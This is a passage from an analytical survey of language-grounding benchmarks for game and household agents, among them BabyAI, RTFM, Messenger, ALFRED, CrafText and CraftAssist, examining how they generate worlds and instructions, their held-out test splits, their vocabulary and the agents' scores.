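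The easiest levels can have so few possible worlds that training covers nearly all of them. In GoToObj, the agent shares a 6-by-6 room with one object. If both can start on any square, there are 36 × 35 positions, four directions for the agent to face and 18 combinations of colour and shape, or 90,720 starting states. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent on a million demonstrations of each level and evaluated it on 512 episodes. A million random draws would cover nearly all of GoToObj's starting states, about 11 times each on average, so hardly any of the 512 episodes could have been new to the agent.

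GoToLocal, with up to seven distractors, has far too many starting states for them to repeat. But its instructions name only 18 combinations of colour and shape, so each appears in the training set about 55,000 times. The agent's 99.8% success rate shows that it can find a red ball in a room it has never seen, but not that it could understand a phrase it had never received.

### How RTFM builds a rule book

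RTFM's program also generates the rules. In each episode, it randomly assigns monsters to teams and weapon modifiers to elements, then shuffles the manual's sentences so that the agent can't learn to look for the answer in a fixed position.

Zhong and colleagues list nine monsters, three teams, eight modifiers, four elements and eight weapons. Nine monsters can form three teams of three in 1,680 ways, and eight modifiers can form one pair per element in 2,520 ways, which gives about 4.2 million rule books. The paper's count is about half that, at more than 2 million environments for training or testing. It rises to 200 million with variations in wording, and the number of different documents exceeds 15 billion when sentence order also varies. The seven sentences of the fire goblin's manual, for example, can appear in 5,040 orders, all describing the same rules.

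### Held-out tests, from new maps to new rules

A generator can produce new test episodes as easily as training episodes, but what a test shows depends on what the designers held out of training.

Tests on **new maps** show the least about whether an agent understands language. NetHack, a dungeon game in the SILG collection, builds each map from a seed, a number that determines all the random choices. Zhong and colleagues used the first million seeds for training, the second million for choosing the best version of each agent and the third million for testing. The text names one of only three tasks, so an agent could treat it as a label for the task without understanding the words. The basic agent succeeded in 23.8% of test episodes and human experts in 78.1%. The experts failed only by running out of steps, which suggests that the difficulty lies in exploring.

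New rooms look unfamiliar and contain new versions of familiar objects, so an agent has to apply a word such as "mug" to mugs that look different from those in training. ALFRED has 120 rooms, of which 108 appear in training. Its test set has 1,533 instructions for rooms seen in training and 1,529 for eight rooms the agent has never seen.

Shridhar and colleagues' best agent completed 4.0% of tasks in familiar rooms (about 61 tasks) and 0.4% in new ones (about six). When the researchers tested sub-goals separately, on a smaller set of rooms, the agent's score fell from 51% in familiar rooms to 22% in new ones for walking to the right place, and from 100% to 32% for switching things on or off. Heating food was no harder in new rooms (89%, against 85% in familiar ones) because microwaves look much alike. Because the test has only eight new rooms, it gives little evidence of how much scores would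 vary from one unfamiliar house to another, however many instructions it contains.

ALFWorld, which replaces ALFRED's images with a list of the objects in the room, helps to show why agents do worse in new rooms. The basic SILG agent completed 21% of new instructions in familiar rooms and 16% in new rooms, a much smaller gap than in ALFRED. When Zhong and colleagues moved this agent into the 3D rooms and used an image-recognition model to list the objects, it completed 3.0% in familiar rooms and 0.3% in new ones. Perfect object recognition raised these figures to 11.2% and 0.7%. Failure to recognise unfamiliar objects therefore can't explain most of the gap, and the agent probably also had trouble moving around and handling objects.

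**New wordings** test whether an agent has learned more than a fixed set of sentences. Hanjie and colleagues collected 5,316 descriptions for Messenger and kept 1,226 for testing. Most of the test sentences still use familiar names, so they also tried synonyms that had never appeared in training. EMMA won 75% of second-stage test games with the new synonyms, compared with 85% normally. The agent that relied on word counts fell from 41% to 8.5% because it had no counts for the new words. EMMA's advantage was a language model trained on ordinary text, which had presumably already learned that a jet is a kind of plane. CrafText also has a test set for rewording.

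**New combinations of known parts** require an agent to understand each part separately. Messenger has 12 entities and three roles, so 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 games are possible. Hanjie and colleagues used 44 for training, 32 for validation (choosing the best version of each agent) and 32 for testing. In the test games, an entity is the message holder or the goal only if it never had that role in training, so an agent that has memorised the entities' usual roles does worse than guessing, as txt2π did.

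In *Think Once, Act Fast*, Lai, Li and Liu (2026) made two 150-episode tests from BabyAI, one with new maps and one with new combinations. The second contained colour-object pairings and sequences of instructions that appeared in neither the first test nor training. The agents were language models that received the game as text. Success rates on the new maps and new combinations were 99% and 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 79% and 64% for Qwen3.8-27B, and 73% and 92% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's 19-point gain is too large to be chance, so the two tests probably differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to novelty. The pairings were also new only relative to the benchmark's own training episodes, since a language model has certainly seen phrases like "yellow key" before.

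Testing on **new rules** is the strongest of these tests when the new rules contradict those of earlier games. In RTFM, no assignment of monster, team, modifier and element occurs in both the training and the test games. In the simplest version, txt2π did almost as well on the test games as in training, but in the full game it did 18 points worse.

Even so, there are only 27 possible pairings of a monster with a team and 32 of a modifier with an element. An agent that has played millions of games has presumably seen nearly all of these 59 facts, so a test manual mostly presents familiar facts in a new combination. Remembering a single fact doesn't help, because a fact such as "fanatical beats fire" holds in only about a quarter of games.

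In their side experiment with letters, Zhong and colleagues also used harder splits, with pairings and even letters that never occurred in training. On these splits, they measured how quickly agents learned the new games with further training. Agents trained on the original games learned much faster than agents starting from scratch. This shows that some of what they had learned carried over, but it is weaker evidence than winning the new games without further training would be.

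SILG classes both RTFM and Messenger as tests of new rules, yet its basic agent won 88.8% of test games in the simplest RTFM and 0% in the first stage of Messenger. Much of the difference probably comes from the train-test splits, which make memorised facts useless in RTFM and misleading in Messenger. RTFM is also easier because its board and manual use the same words.

### How much variety an agent needs

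To measure the effect of variety, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each Procgen game, always for 200 million steps, and tested them on levels outside the training set. When the training set was small, agents did much better on their training levels than on new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, the score on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough. The researchers attribute this to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum.

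*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a gap between training and test performance in CoinRun, a game with generated levels. The gap was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable with 16,000.

These games mostly test seeing and reacting, so we can't infer from their numbers how many rule books or instructions a language benchmark needs. They do suggest that Messenger's training set is easy to memorise. In its first stage, three entities occupy three of four fixed squares, which gives 24 layouts per game and about a thousand combinations of game and layout. Zhong and colleagues made a similar estimate for their letter game, which has 24,360 board layouts and 4,060 sets of training rules. An agent plays about 5 million episodes, so the chance that it has already seen a given starting position is only about 5%.

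For language, the closest evidence comes from *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019). An agent in a simulated 3D room received instructions such as "find a helicopter". In one experiment, it learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When asked to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time, so it had learned "lift" as something separate from the objects it had lifted.

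Negation was harder. In a room with two objects, "find a not box" meant finding the one that wasn't a box. The agent learned the plain instruction for every object but the negated one for only some, and was then tested on negated instructions for the rest.

| Objects with negated instructions in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
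| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With two objects in the room, guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The agent trained on six negated words did worse because it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five training objects. With 100 words, treating "not" as a general operation apparently became easier than memorising a separate set of objects for each word. An agent could thus get perfect training scores on a benchmark with six object names while misunderstanding "not".

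The agent's point of view also mattered. Hill and colleagues trained agents to move three objects onto a bed, then tested them on seven others. Agents that saw a whole 9-by-9 grid from above succeeded 40% of the time, against 63% for agents in the 3D room. Grid-world agents with a 5-by-5 view centred on themselves succeeded 60% of the time. There were only five agents per condition, and the grid-world results varied widely, but both improvements over the full-grid view were statistically significant. The researchers think it helps that the agent is always in the same place in its own view.

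The agent's view matters when comparing benchmarks, because BabyAI shows the agent a patch of squares in front of it, while RTFM and Messenger show the whole board. However, SILG reports that adding a centred view to its basic agent helped only in NetHack. It suggests the view was redundant elsewhere because the agent already received each square's position relative to itself.

Hill and colleagues also compared an agent that could walk around with a model that chose between two objects from a single picture. On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent was right 100% of the time and the model 80%. An agent that moves sees the same object from many angles, and counts of levels or instructions don't include this variety.

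Agents need more training data when the worlds are more varied. BabyAI agents learning from a scripted expert needed 8,000 to 12,000 demonstrations to reach 99% success when the target was always a red ball among grey boxes, 50,000 to 62,000 when the distractors could be anything, and 149,000 to 193,000 when the target changed as well. Training in one kind of world may not help in another. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that, in preliminary experiments, language-model agents improved in the environment they trained on but got worse in environments they hadn't trained on.

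### Where generation goes wrong

A program can generate worlds that no agent can solve. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each Procgen game are solvable, but they don't guarantee it. BabyAI counts a level as solved at a 99% success rate, so if 1% of missions were impossible, a perfect agent would only just reach the threshold. BabyAI's scripted expert helps check for this because it can demonstrate a solution in every level. Text can also contain errors. Hanjie and colleagues left their crowd workers' typing errors in place, and one description calls a plane a "plan", so the agent has to work out the plane's role from the other sentences.

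Other generated worlds are too easy. In GoToLocal, the scripted expert takes about five steps on average, with a standard deviation of nearly three, so the agent starts almost next to its target in a fair number of episodes.

Sometimes the task is already done when the episode starts. Suppose a program places a ball and a box at random in a 6-by-6 room and gives the instruction "put the ball next to the box". Of the 630 possible pairs of squares, 60 are side by side, so the two objects start next to each other in 9.5% of episodes. If success depends only on the final state, an agent that never moves succeeds in those episodes. Designers can prevent this by running the success checker on the starting state and discarding any world that passes.

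Having many worlds also doesn't lower the score of an agent that can't read. An agent that guesses can win 25% of the time in RTFM, which has 15 billion documents, but at most 17% of the time in Messenger, which has 44 training games.

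## Vocabulary, instruction length and rewording

Papers that introduce a language benchmark often describe its instructions as diverse, which can refer to the number of instructions, distinct words, distinct goals, or ways of stating each goal. A benchmark can have many of one and few of another. A program that fills in "collect N stones" for every N up to 1,000 produces 1,000 instructions and 1,000 goals with hardly any vocabulary. If 1,000 people each write a request for one stone, their 1,000 instructions use far more distinct words but all set the same goal.

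The table compares three benchmarks on all four measures. Messenger's texts describe rules, so its third row gives the number of possible facts in a description about who plays which role.

| | BabyAI | Messenger | CrafText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible instructions | 5,316 descriptions | 3,924 instructions |
| Different words | 31 | 1,125 | about 3,000 |
| Different meanings | about 3 × 10¹⁸ goals | 36 pairings of an entity with a role | 476 goals |
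| Ways to state each | 1 for a single task, up to 8 for a long sequence | about 150 | 5 or 6 |

CrafText's 476 goals with six wordings each would make 2,856 instructions, fewer than the reported total. The benchmark's three difficulty levels share some goals, so their goal counts add up to 596, which would explain most of the gap.

For a test of grounding, the number of goals and the number of wordings per goal matter more than the total number of instructions. With many goals, the agent has to use the text to find out which one applies, and with many wordings for each goal, it can't treat a sentence as a fixed code. A large vocabulary helps only if the agent has to tell the words apart.

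### How 31 words make 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions

BabyAI's instructions are in Baby Language, a small part of English that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues define with a grammar. Slightly simplified, its main rules are:

```
instruction = part | part, then part | part after you part
part        = clause | clause and clause
clause      = go to OBJECT | pick up OBJECT | open OBJECT
              | put OBJECT next to OBJECT
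OBJECT      = article + colour (or none) + type + location (or none)
```

The vertical bars separate alternatives. To write an instruction, a program starts at the top line, picks an alternative, and replaces each name with one of that name's alternatives until only English words remain. It might pick "part after you part", turn each part into a single clause, and produce "go to the red ball after you open a door".

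The last two rules produce 59,360 clauses, and the joining words "and", "then" and "after" combine these into 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions. Without those three words, the language would have 28 words instead of 31 and only 59,360 instructions.

The total number of instructions overstates their variety. About 96% of them consist of four "put" clauses, because "put" clauses have the most slots to fill. Many instructions also mean the same thing. "And" doesn't order the tasks, so "A and B" sets the same goal as "B and A", and "X, then Y" sets the same goal as "Y after you X". A typical four-clause instruction therefore has eight equivalent forms, which leaves about 3 × 10¹⁸ different goals. The researchers trained an agent for each level on a million demonstrations, which could cover at most one instruction in 25 trillion.

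That last figure is also the best argument for using the grammar. An agent that succeeds at the hardest level, which uses the whole language, can't have memorised the instructions, so it must have learned something about how words combine.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues chose an artificial language so that they could control exactly what each instruction means and generate as many as they needed. The drawback is that a ball is always a "ball" and "go to" never becomes "walk over to", so an agent can master Baby Language without knowing any synonyms.

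### Templates, crowd workers and players

RTFM also generates its text by program, but from templates that people wrote. Hanjie and colleagues count 32 of them, with blanks for the names of monsters, teams and weapons. The program picks the facts before it fills in the blanks, so every manual is true of its game and the designer always knows what it means. RTFM needs this because it generates a new manual for every game. But a goblin is always called "goblin", and an agent that has played enough games can learn where each template puts the answer.

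Hanjie and colleagues decided against extending RTFM with sentences written by people. A writer would have to describe monsters, teams, elements, modifiers and their weaknesses, and "goblin" has few synonyms. Messenger's language is richer partly because its rules are simpler: it has only three roles and a fixed goal, so an untrained person can describe any part of it in a sentence.

The researchers collected the text in two rounds. In the first, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, reworded example sentences while keeping three words unchanged: the entity, its role and an adjective. This produced 82 templates. The researchers then filled the blanks with synonyms, such as "opponent" or "adversary" for "enemy", and paid workers to reword the results freely. One description begins "the top-secret paperwork is in the crook's possession", a wording that filling in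 the blanks would not have produced. At 25 cents for each pair of sentences, the 5,316 descriptions cost roughly $660.

The unusual wording complicates testing, because a new sentence can differ from the training sentences in its words, its structure or both. When Hanjie and colleagues tested their agent, EMMA, on unfamiliar synonyms, they went back to templates and changed only the names. The fall from 85% to 75% is therefore mostly an effect of vocabulary and doesn't show how the agent would cope with an unfamiliar sentence structure.

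The goals of MineDojo's 1,581 programmatic tasks come from templates that vary the material, quantity or terrain, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks have "limited language variations". The language of the 1,560 creative tasks is more varied and natural. The researchers wrote 216 of them, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and got 302 from GPT-3. Nobody could write a success checker for the creative tasks, so their scores are less certain than those of the programmatic tasks.

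People wrote all of ALFRED's text. Shridhar and colleagues showed workers a video of each of 8,055 demonstrations, with coloured bars marking the sub-goals, and asked them to tell a "smart robot" how to do the same. Each worker wrote at least one sentence per sub-goal and a summary of the whole task. At least three people described each demonstration, which gave 25,743 descriptions. Other workers then read the three descriptions of a demonstration without seeing the video and rejected any that described different actions, because of errors such as "egg" for "potato".

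The researchers chose three descriptions per demonstration based on a trial in which they collected up to six for each of more than 700 demonstrations. After the third, each new description added fewer than ten new words on average. This is a sensible way to decide when to stop collecting descriptions, although it tracks only vocabulary and would miss new orderings of the same words.

People also disagree about what they see. When three workers summarised the same ALFRED task, one asked for a clean rag on the top shelf of a rack, another asked for a pink towel to be washed and returned to its shelf, and the third wrote only "Clean a red cloth."

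The summaries describe the object as a rag, a towel or a cloth, and as pink or red. The third summary also leaves out half the task, which is to put the clean cloth back on the rack. An agent that received only that sentence could follow it completely and still fail the checker. Some of ALFRED's difficulty therefore comes from goals that don't contain enough information. The step-by-step directions usually supply what is missing, and people who had both the goal and the directions succeeded 91% of the time.

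### CraftAssist's four kinds of command

CraftAssist combines all these methods, so it is useful for comparing them. Gray and colleagues released four sets of commands and paired each command with a structured version the bot can carry out.

| Source | Commands | How people or programs produced them |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 800,000 | A program filled in templates |
| Reworded | 25,402 | Workers rephrased generated commands |
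| Prompted | 2,513 | Workers read what the bot can do and suggested commands |
| In-game | 708 | Workers played Minecraft with the bot and typed what they liked |

*CraftAssist Instruction Parsing* (Jernite, Srinet and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team collected the commands. Its counts differ somewhat, with about 32,000 reworded commands, 1,265 prompted and 817 in-game. The team wrote 3,900 templates. One combines a movement verb, a phrase such as "a little" and a direction, and can produce "go a little to the left". Each generated command comes with its structure, so these examples need no human labelling.

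The reworded commands are almost as easy to label as the originals, because the worker changes the sentence but not its meaning. The original structure still applies, and the worker only has to mark which new words correspond to the old ones. But the worker starts from a request the designers already thought of, so rewording adds new phrasing rather than new requests.

The players came up with new requests without knowing what the bot could do, and spent much of their time asking it to build things. Some of their commands described actions that the bot's grammar doesn't include, which templates can never produce and rewordings of templates hardly ever will. The 708 in-game commands are the most informative part of the dataset for judging how an assistant would cope with real users, but they make up less than 0.1% of it.

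The prompted and in-game commands were also the most expensive to label. Three people answered multiple-choice questions about the meaning of each one, and Jernite and colleagues kept a command only if at least two of them gave exactly the same answers. This keeps mistakes out, but it probably also removes many of the commands that people found ambiguous, which are among the hardest for a bot.

CraftAssist's text tests a narrower skill than the text of the other benchmarks, because the parser that interprets commands has no access to the world. For "go to the blue house", the parser outputs a movement command whose target has the name "house" and the colour "blue", both copied from the sentence. A separate program then searches the bot's memory for an object with those labels. Copying lets the parser handle words that were not in its training data. If a player asks the bot to go to the gazebo,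 the parser can copy "gazebo", and the command works if someone has already told the bot which building is the gazebo. A large vocabulary is therefore much less of an obstacle for this design than for an agent that has to learn from rewards what each word refers to.

### Why a longer text isn't always harder

Benchmark papers often report instruction length, which is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to difficulty. One ALFRED worker's directions for cooking a slice of potato are 96 words long, but they consist almost entirely of simple steps in the order the agent needs them, such as going to the table, picking up the knife and slicing the potato. The agent can follow each sentence without remembering the previous ones.

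The manual in RTFM's fire goblin game is shorter, at about 65 words, but harder to use. Zhong and colleagues list seven steps from goal to victory, and the agent needs the results of the earlier steps to do the later ones.

A task can also include a long text but require little reading. Suppose an agent needs to know how many stones a furnace takes and receives a 500-word article on furnaces, with only one number in it. A program that looks for a digit will find the answer. Another 500 words without numbers wouldn't make the task harder for that program, though they might confuse an agent that tries to use everything it reads.

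The longest instructions in Baby Language have 72 words, made up of four "put" clauses with every optional word filled in. An agent can interpret each clause separately and then only has to get the order right. The instruction "open a door" has only three words, but if the door is locked, the agent has to work out that it needs a key.

CrafText gives the clearest example of instruction length changing while the goal stays the same. "Put a stone block just left of the smelter" has nine words. Another wording of the same goal, in the examples from Volovikova and colleagues, has 34, including "thy charge is to take a stone, sturdy and unyielding". The extra 25 words add nothing that the agent needs. They make the relevant words harder to find, but that is a different difficulty from linking several facts together.

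A more useful description of a text would give the number of facts the agent has to combine and how many of them it can identify only after finding another. The potato directions are longer than the goblin manual, but they contain almost no facts of the second kind.

### How CrafText builds its instructions

CrafText separates goals from wordings more explicitly than the other benchmarks. A scenario is a general kind of task, such as building a square. A goal fixes the details of a scenario, for example a 3-by-3 square of stone. Each goal is worded as several instructions, such as "Construct a square using 9 rock blocks".

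The scenarios fall into four categories:

- Achievement tasks ask for ordinary feats in the game, alone or in combination, and sometimes forbid one, as in "Craft a wooden pickaxe but avoid making a stone pickaxe."
- Building tasks ask for lines, squares and crosses.
- Localization tasks ask the agent to place something at a given distance and direction from something else.
- Conditional tasks depend on order, as in "Craft a sword after gathering two stones."

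Someone who knows the game wrote one checker function per scenario. Each function takes the details as settings, so the same code can check a square of wood or of stone. A program listed the possible combinations of settings, and the researchers selected some as goals. They then gave GPT-4 the checker's code and had it write an instruction for each goal, with five rewordings. They prompted it to use synonyms, varied word order and a broad vocabulary, and to sort the rewordings from simplest to most complex.

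This method takes little extra work to scale up. Volovikova and colleagues estimate that the same checkers could support 2,895 goals and more than 14,000 instructions. The extra instructions would add new combinations of materials, sizes and directions, but no new kinds of task.

GPT-4 writes the call that connects each sentence to its checker and settings, so a sentence can end up with the wrong goal or no sensible goal. The team nevertheless stresses that GPT-4 only supplies language and has no part in checking success. One published example reads "Arrange the tables in a square pattern using 9 stone blocks", and it isn't clear whether the square should consist of tables or stones. The researchers also illustrate rewording with a goal to place a stone to the left of a furnace, which becomes "place a stone block one block north of it", a different goal. If many sentences had such faults,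 even a perfect reader would lose points. ALFRED's designers checked for this by having people carry out 100 of the tasks, and the same test would be useful here.

CrafText's instructions use a large vocabulary, but each one only has to identify one of 476 goals, which takes about nine yes-or-no decisions (log₂ 476 ≈ 8.9). Identifying a goal in Baby Language takes about 61. An agent could therefore do well on CrafText's training instructions by classifying sentences into a few hundred categories. CrafText's two held-out test sets are meant to detect this.

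The Paraphrased set rewords goals from training. For example, the agent is trained to place a stone to the left of the "furnace", "kiln" or "heating station", and tested with "smelter" or "foundry" for the same object. The New Objects set contains new combinations of familiar things. An agent that has placed stones beside a furnace might have to place a furnace four blocks above a stone, or one that has built squares out of plants might have to build a square out of stone.

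### What the agents scored

Volovikova and colleagues trained four agents on CrafText's medium-difficulty tasks. PPO-T uses DistilBERT, a small frozen language model, to encode the whole instruction as a single vector, which the agent combines with its visual input. PPO-T+ does the same with a plan of up to five short steps that GPT-4 writes from the instruction. The FiLM agent uses the instruction to adjust how it processes the image, and Dynalang learns to predict what will happen next.

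Each cell in the table gives three success rates: on the training instructions, on reworded instructions and on new combinations.

| Agent | Conditional | Building | Localization | Achievements | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-T | 0.15 / 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.33 / 0.35 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.50 / 0.34 | 0.40 / 0.36 / 0.22 |
| PPO-T+ | 0.17 / 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.19 | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.45 / 0.35 / 0.28 |
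| FiLM | 0.07 / 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.38 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.29 / 0.30 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.53 / 0.38 | 0.43 / 0.35 / 0.26 |
| Dynalang | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.12 / 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.15 / 0.05 / 0.10 |

The three better agents lost more points on new combinations than on new wordings. PPO-T lost 4 points on new wordings and 18 on new combinations, and the FiLM agent lost 8 and 17. Volovikova and colleagues conclude that agents have trouble recombining what they have learned, and that planning helps, since PPO-T+ did best on new combinations.

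The second drop is hard to interpret, because a new goal can also be harder to carry out. A furnace takes more work to obtain than a stone, so an agent that understands both instructions could still fail more often at "place the furnace" than at "place the stone". The two sets of goals may differ in difficulty. On conditional tasks, the FiLM agent succeeded more than twice as often on the new combinations (0.17) as on those it had trained on (0.07). Training a second agent directly on the held-out goals would show how high an agent can score on them.

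The rewording test is less confounded because the goals stay the same. Rewording lowered performance mostly in the building and achievement tasks and made no difference in the localization tasks. The agents may not have relied much on the words of the localization instructions. An agent that often places a table near water anyway will sometimes satisfy "place the table to the left of the lake" however the instruction is worded. Testing an agent that receives no text would help to settle this, but all four agents receive text.

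Some of the published numbers also look wrong. Each of the four agents has the same building score on both test sets, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Dynalang's overall score of 0.05 on reworded instructions doesn't fit its scores in the four categories, since no weighting of the categories produces both that figure and PPO-T's 0.36. The general pattern probably still holds, but differences of a few points are weak evidence.

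PPO-T+ lost 10 points when the instructions were reworded, more than PPO-T. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may write a different plan when the instruction changes. But the plans should have had nearly the same content, because GPT-4 can identify a smelter as a furnace, and the planning prompt tells it to replace any wrong term with the game's own name. The acting agent may have grown used to particular phrases in the plans. If so, using GPT-4 to interpret the instructions shifted the sensitivity to wording from the instructions to the plans without removing it.

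One goal shows the effect of wording with little else to confuse it. The agent had to place two crafting tables in a line, and the researchers report its success rate for three instructions. The first reads "Make a line of 2 blocks using table", and the other two replace most of its words:

| How the instruction asks for a line | How it refers to the crafting table | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Make a line" | "using table" | 0.85 |
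| "Construct a row" | "with the crafting station" | 0.46 |
| "Arrange a sequence" | "with the crafting platform" | 0.33 |

The goal and the checker are the same in all three cases, so the agent could do the task but often failed to recognise it. If each instruction ran in 50 worlds, as in the main tests, the fall from 0.85 to 0.33 is far too large to be chance. The third sentence isn't a perfect paraphrase, though. Players use a crafting table to make other things, so a person could reasonably read "with the crafting platform" as naming the tool rather than the blocks to build with.

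Averaged over many tasks, the success rate was 0.37 when instructions named objects directly and 0.28 when they used synonyms. This 9-point drop is more typical of rewording than the 52-point drop in the crafting-table example.

The study also tested three language models on the easy tasks without training them in the game. These DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, scored 0.15 to 0.21 on single achievements and 0.06 to 0.09 on new combinations, where the better trained agents scored 0.34 to 0.43. Models of that size know the word "kiln", so their low scores must come mainly from playing badly. A low CrafText score on its own therefore isn't evidence of a small vocabulary.

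### Ornate sentences and ordinary requests

CrafText's wordings can be criticized as unlike the way people talk. One training instruction places the furnace "in the relentless dance of stone and fire". A player who wants a stone next to a furnace would type something like "put a stone left of the furnace", and a misspelling would be more likely than a description of the furnace as ever-watching. The prompt encouraged this style through its requirements for a broad vocabulary and sentences of increasing complexity.

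The style also inflates the vocabulary count. Words such as "vigilant" and "unyielding" add to the benchmark's vocabulary of about 3,000 words, but no goal depends on them. An agent only has to tell apart far fewer words, namely the names of materials and objects, their synonyms, and the terms for shapes, numbers, directions and order.

Volovikova and colleagues call the absence of human-written instructions the study's main limitation, and say that generated text may lack the depth and nuance of what people write. They also note that CrafText has no conversation, so an agent cannot ask what the speaker meant.

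The objection is only partly right. The three crafting-table sentences are plain, and the agent still lost more than half its successes when they were reworded. An agent that can't match "crafting station" to "table" will also have trouble with ordinary requests. Finding the relevant phrase in a flowery sentence is also a legitimate skill to test, as long as readers don't treat the score as a prediction of how the agent would handle human speech.

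Such a prediction could be wrong in either direction. Human requests are usually shorter than GPT-4's, which should make them easier, but they also leave out details, as "Clean a red cloth" does. GPT-4 was given the checker's code when it wrote each CrafText instruction, so its sentences usually mention every detail the checker tests. People also ask for things the designers did not anticipate, as CraftAssist's players did.

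Collecting five human rewordings of each of CrafText's 476 goals would cost only about $300 at the rate Messenger's workers earned, or about $1,700 at ALFRED's rate of 70 cents per annotation. Running the same agents on the human and GPT-4 wordings would show how much of the drop from rewording comes from GPT-4's style.

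## Objects, actions and chains of prerequisites

Volovikova and colleagues compared CrafText with other benchmarks partly by whether each game has more than 50 objects. ALFRED, CraftAssist, MineDojo and CrafText met this criterion, while BabyAI, RTFM and Messenger didn't. The number of objects is a weak measure of how much an agent has to understand. In a furniture shop where the agent can only walk up to things, 100 kinds of furniture require 100 nouns and a single skill. A kitchen with an apple, a knife and a fridge can require more understanding, because the agent can carry, slice or chill the apple, and slicing can't be undone.

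A better description of a game would also give the number of actions possible on each object, the number of lasting changes, and the number of steps an agent has to complete before an action works.

### How a few objects make many goals

Suppose an instruction can tell the agent to go to, pick up or open an object of any type in the game. The table shows how many goals are possible with four object types and with eight.

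| What an instruction can request | 4 object types | 8 object types |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 4 | 8 |
| Do any one of the three actions | 12 | 24 |
| Put one object next to another type of object | 12 | 56 |
| The same, on one of four sides | 48 | 224 |
| The same, on one of four sides and at one of four distances | 192 | 896 |

Doubling the number of object types doubles the number of goals in the first two rows and multiplies it by nearly five in the others. A game with 50 object types where walking is the only action has 50 goals, about a quarter of the 192 in a game with four types whose goals include sides and distances.

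CrafText has a scenario like the one in the last row. Volovikova and colleagues count 512 possible goals for it in one place and 120 in another, so even a game's designers can get very different totals depending on which combinations they allow. Joining two scenarios multiplies the number of goals. For tasks that combine building a line with placing an object, they count 25 × 25 = 625 possible goals and wrote five of them.

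Large totals like these are easy to produce by combining terms. An agent that knows the words for the objects, sides and distances needs no new words for the 896 goals. Some combinations are also impossible, so Fan and colleagues had to remove tasks such as growing certain plants in a desert when they generated MineDojo's goals this way.

### What agents can do with the objects

| | BabyAI | ALFRED | CraftAssist | MineDojo |
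|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 4 types in 6 colours | 58 types, plus 26 types of receptacle | A few hundred types of block | Hundreds of items, plus animals and monsters |
| Actions on them | Pick up, drop, open, unlock | Pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off, slice | Ready-made routines such as move, build, destroy and dig | Use, drop, attack, craft, equip, place, destroy |
| Lasting changes | Objects move, doors open | Food becomes hot, cold, clean or sliced | Blocks appear and disappear | Terrain changes, items run out, creatures die |
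| Steps required first | Finding a key | Fetching a knife, finding a sink | None for materials | Long chains of tools |

To act on an object in ALFRED, an agent must choose an action and then mark the object's pixels in the image. The simulator picks the object whose outline overlaps most with this mask, measured as the area the two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. If a mask covers 120 pixels and 80 of them fall on an apple that covers 100, the apple scores 80 / (120 + 100 − 80) = 0.57. If the other 40 fall on a bowl that covers 400, the bowl scores 40 / (120 + 400 − 40) = 0.08, so the agent gets the apple.

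In ALFRED, an agent selects an object by marking its pixels in the image. This is closer to what a robot has to do than choosing "apple" from a list, but the agent can fail at it for reasons unrelated to language. Shridhar and colleagues tested their best agent on single steps after an expert's demonstration had prepared the scene. It picked up the right object 32% of the time in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones, and succeeded at putting an object down 81% and 46% of the time.

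Some mistakes in ALFRED are permanent. If the task is to put a clean apple in the fridge and the agent slices the only apple, it can no longer succeed. An agent therefore can't undo one plan and try another, as some navigation agents do. An episode also ends after more than ten failed actions, such as trying to pick up a counter top, which leaves less room for guessing than in BabyAI. Other changes are hard to see. A closed microwave looks much the same before and after the agent heats an egg in it, and the agents Shridhar and colleagues trained sometimes heated the same egg several times.

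CraftAssist has far more object types but hardly any of these difficulties. Gray and colleagues assume that players use Minecraft's creative mode, where materials are unlimited. In survival mode, a player has to make a bed from three blocks of wood and three of wool, while in creative mode the bed is already available. The bot's build routine copies a blueprint into the world and places glass the same way as brick, so the hundreds of block types add names and colours but almost no new behaviour. The bot can also undo its last task.

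MineDojo has only seven actions on objects, but their effects depend on the agent's equipment. For example, "use" shears a sheep if the agent is holding shears. The "craft" action takes the number of a recipe. The programmed goals cover surviving, harvesting hundreds of materials and objects, making better and better tools, and fighting. One combat task gives the agent diamond armour, a diamond sword and a shield, and sends it to Minecraft's underworld to fight a zombie pigman.

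### How CraftAssist finds the blue house

CraftAssist's parser doesn't take the state of the world as input, so its output for "go to the blue house" is the same whether the world contains one blue house, five or none.

The program that searches the bot's memory does all the matching between descriptions and objects. If it finds an object with the right labels, it creates a movement task with that object's coordinates. The memory contains groups of connected blocks that don't occur naturally or that someone placed. The bot works out an object's colour from its most common blocks and learns names from what players say. For "the barn left of the house", it looks for the closest barn to the speaker's left. The bot can also ask the player which object they mean.

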